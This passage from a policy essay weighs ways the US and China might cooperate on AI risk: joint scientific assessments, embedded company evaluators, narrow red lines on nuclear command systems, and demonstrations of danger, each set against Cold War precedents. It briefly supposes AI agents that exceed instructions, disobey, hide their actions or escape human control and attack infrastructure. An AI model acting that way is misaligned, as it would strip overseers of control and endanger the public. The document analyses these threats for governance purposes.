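Several existing bodies could play this part for AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on advanced AI for governments. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first edition, published in January 2025. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition in February 2026. That month the United Nations General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for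 AI, so it would most readily accept an assessment from the panel that the United States opposed.

Unofficial meetings have gone further. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists, who proposed at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. American and Chinese scientists also know each other's work well. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign author.

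A joint scientific assessment is most likely to fail at the last step, when scientists have to persuade leaders. An American expert community supplied much of the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, but it did so from inside the government. Trump has called warnings of extinction a hoax, and a better report is unlikely to change his mind. The assessment would also have to report that experts' estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and an official who wanted to race could quote the lowest estimates.

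### Evaluators inside companies

Governments do not own the models, but evaluators working inside AI companies would partly make up for this because they could see the evidence that companies keep to themselves.

The INF Treaty is an unusually close precedent. It let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for as long as 13 years. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and the Soviets in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, and parts of the two missiles looked alike. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors at missile bases could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads.

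Fujimoto and Benz use this example to show that AI lacks an objective standard like the one any trained physicist could use to check a neutron reading. Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside an AI model, but experts do not yet generally accept their results as conclusive. An evaluator might therefore be on site with full access and still not know whether the next model would obey its operators.

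The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, and the auditors promised under the White House accord, could tell Washington much more than it now knows. They would do little for Beijing, because companies would choose them and American law would protect what they saw. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an auditor paid by OpenAI, just as American officials would have little reason to trust one paid by Alibaba. Neither government has publicly offered to admit the other's inspectors, a step that took the United States and the Soviet Union four decades.

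### Narrow red lines

A red line forbids one act that both sides already fear, so they can agree on it without measuring AI capability or agreeing about superintelligence. The obvious example is keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House thinks agreements about AI may be easier to reach in the nuclear field than elsewhere. It also thinks the speed of AI development matters less here than people assume, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology.

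Sisson and Jiang published more detailed proposals in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times describes what each of them wants:

- Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
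- Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and add a military hotline for AI incidents.

Their reasoning starts with an AI system entering a nuclear command network. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by someone else, and the country under attack might have minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the intrusion. One side's defensive AI could also respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might treat that response as an attack. The red line would make a deliberate attack less likely, and the countries could use the hotline to help explain an accidental one.

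The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade countries to put nuclear weapons into orbit. The ban was easy to accept because neither superpower much wanted orbiting bombs, but it left a gap, as such rules usually do. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle, and Washington decided that this did not break the treaty. A rule about "human control" could leave a similar gap by allowing a commander to approve whatever the machine recommends.

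Checking compliance would be harder than it was in space. If an intruder enters a nuclear command network, the victim may not be able to tell who sent it, whether a person or a machine started the operation, or whether the aim was to spy or to attack. A rule about who may order an attack also would not cover an AI agent that escaped human control and attacked without an order.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding are in line with them, but according to Perry World House, governments have made no formal commitment to renounce AI that launches nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says both countries show signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. They could do this and still keep a promise to leave humans in charge of the final decision, but it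 makes that promise more important.

### Whether a demonstration would speed up the rival

Several of these proposals depend on convincing a rival that AI is dangerous, but strong evidence of danger may also be evidence of power. A government that watches an AI agent shut down a simulated power grid might decide that nobody should build such agents, or that it needs some of its own.

The United States tried showing the Soviet Union what the bomb could do. On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch presented his plan, it dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of old ships at Bikini Atoll in front of invited foreign observers, including two from the Soviet Union. The bomb missed its aiming point and sank only five ships, which disappointed many who came to watch. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* said the test had undermined belief that the Americans were serious about atomic disarmament. The demonstration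 did not produce an agreement, but it probably did not speed up the Soviet bomb, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme the year before.

Publishing information was riskier. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It left out the bomb's design but described several ways of making the material for one. The Soviet Union translated it and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet scientists also had help from spies, so nobody can say how much time the report saved them.

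To make a government prefer restraint, a demonstration would have to raise its estimate of the chance of disaster above the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile, and that level rises with the value of winning. In the invented race between two governments introduced earlier, winning alone was worth 100, a disaster was worth −1,000 and mutual restraint was worth 10, which put the threshold at 8.2%. Suppose a demonstration raises one government's estimate from 2% to 12%. If nothing else changes, it now prefers mutual restraint. But if the demonstration also persuades it that winning is worth 300, the threshold rises to (300 − 10) ÷ (300 + 1,000), or about 22%, and the government still prefers to cheat despite its greater fear.

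There is some evidence that Chinese leaders read demonstrations this way. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. But these strikes were a case of AI working well for another country's armed forces, and he might have drawn a different conclusion from a demonstration of AI going wrong.

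The effect of a demonstration therefore depends on what it shows. An army might want an agent that attacks power stations on command, but not one that attacks them against orders. Showing a rival that agents disobey, hide their actions or escalate in simulated crises should raise its estimate of the danger more than its estimate of the benefits. Such a demonstration can still make AI more attractive, because an agent must be quite capable to escape human control, and an ambitious engineer may see disobedience as a fault he can fix.

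Demonstrators can also choose models that the rival already has. A test on a Chinese open-weight model would give Beijing no new capability, just as the 1988 experiment gave neither superpower a better bomb. But demonstrations on older and weaker models are less alarming. The most persuasive demonstration would use the strongest private model, which its owner has the most reason to keep secret.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But the lead also makes Trump unwilling to share anything, and it would give Beijing a reason to treat any American demonstration as a display of strength. The objection is therefore serious for joint tests of frontier models and weaker for shared protocols and exercises, and it hardly applies to incident reports about failures that are already public.

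### The six substitutes compared

The six conditions mostly provide knowledge of the other side and of the danger. None would make the race unwinnable, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to do, or compensate companies for lost business.

| Substitute | Missing condition it might supply | Precedent | Position by December 2026 | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Each side knows the other fears accidents | Accident agreement of 1971; convention after Chernobyl | Channel agreed, no public definition of an incident | The sender may not know, and the receiver may not believe |
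| Common vocabulary | Agreement on what would cause disaster | SALT definitions; nuclear accident scale | On a possible Chinese agenda | The same words can hide different practices |
| Joint tests | Danger that both sides have seen | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Exchange of testing practices expected | May reveal or advertise capability |
| Scientific assessment | Rough agreement on the odds | Pugwash Conferences | Reports and panels exist, without full American support | Leaders can ignore it |
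| Embedded evaluators | Official knowledge of private models | Resident inspectors under the INF Treaty | Promised by American companies | Little reason for Beijing to trust them |
| Narrow red lines | A limited measure both can accept | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Statement of 2024 and unwritten Shenzhen understanding | Very hard to check |
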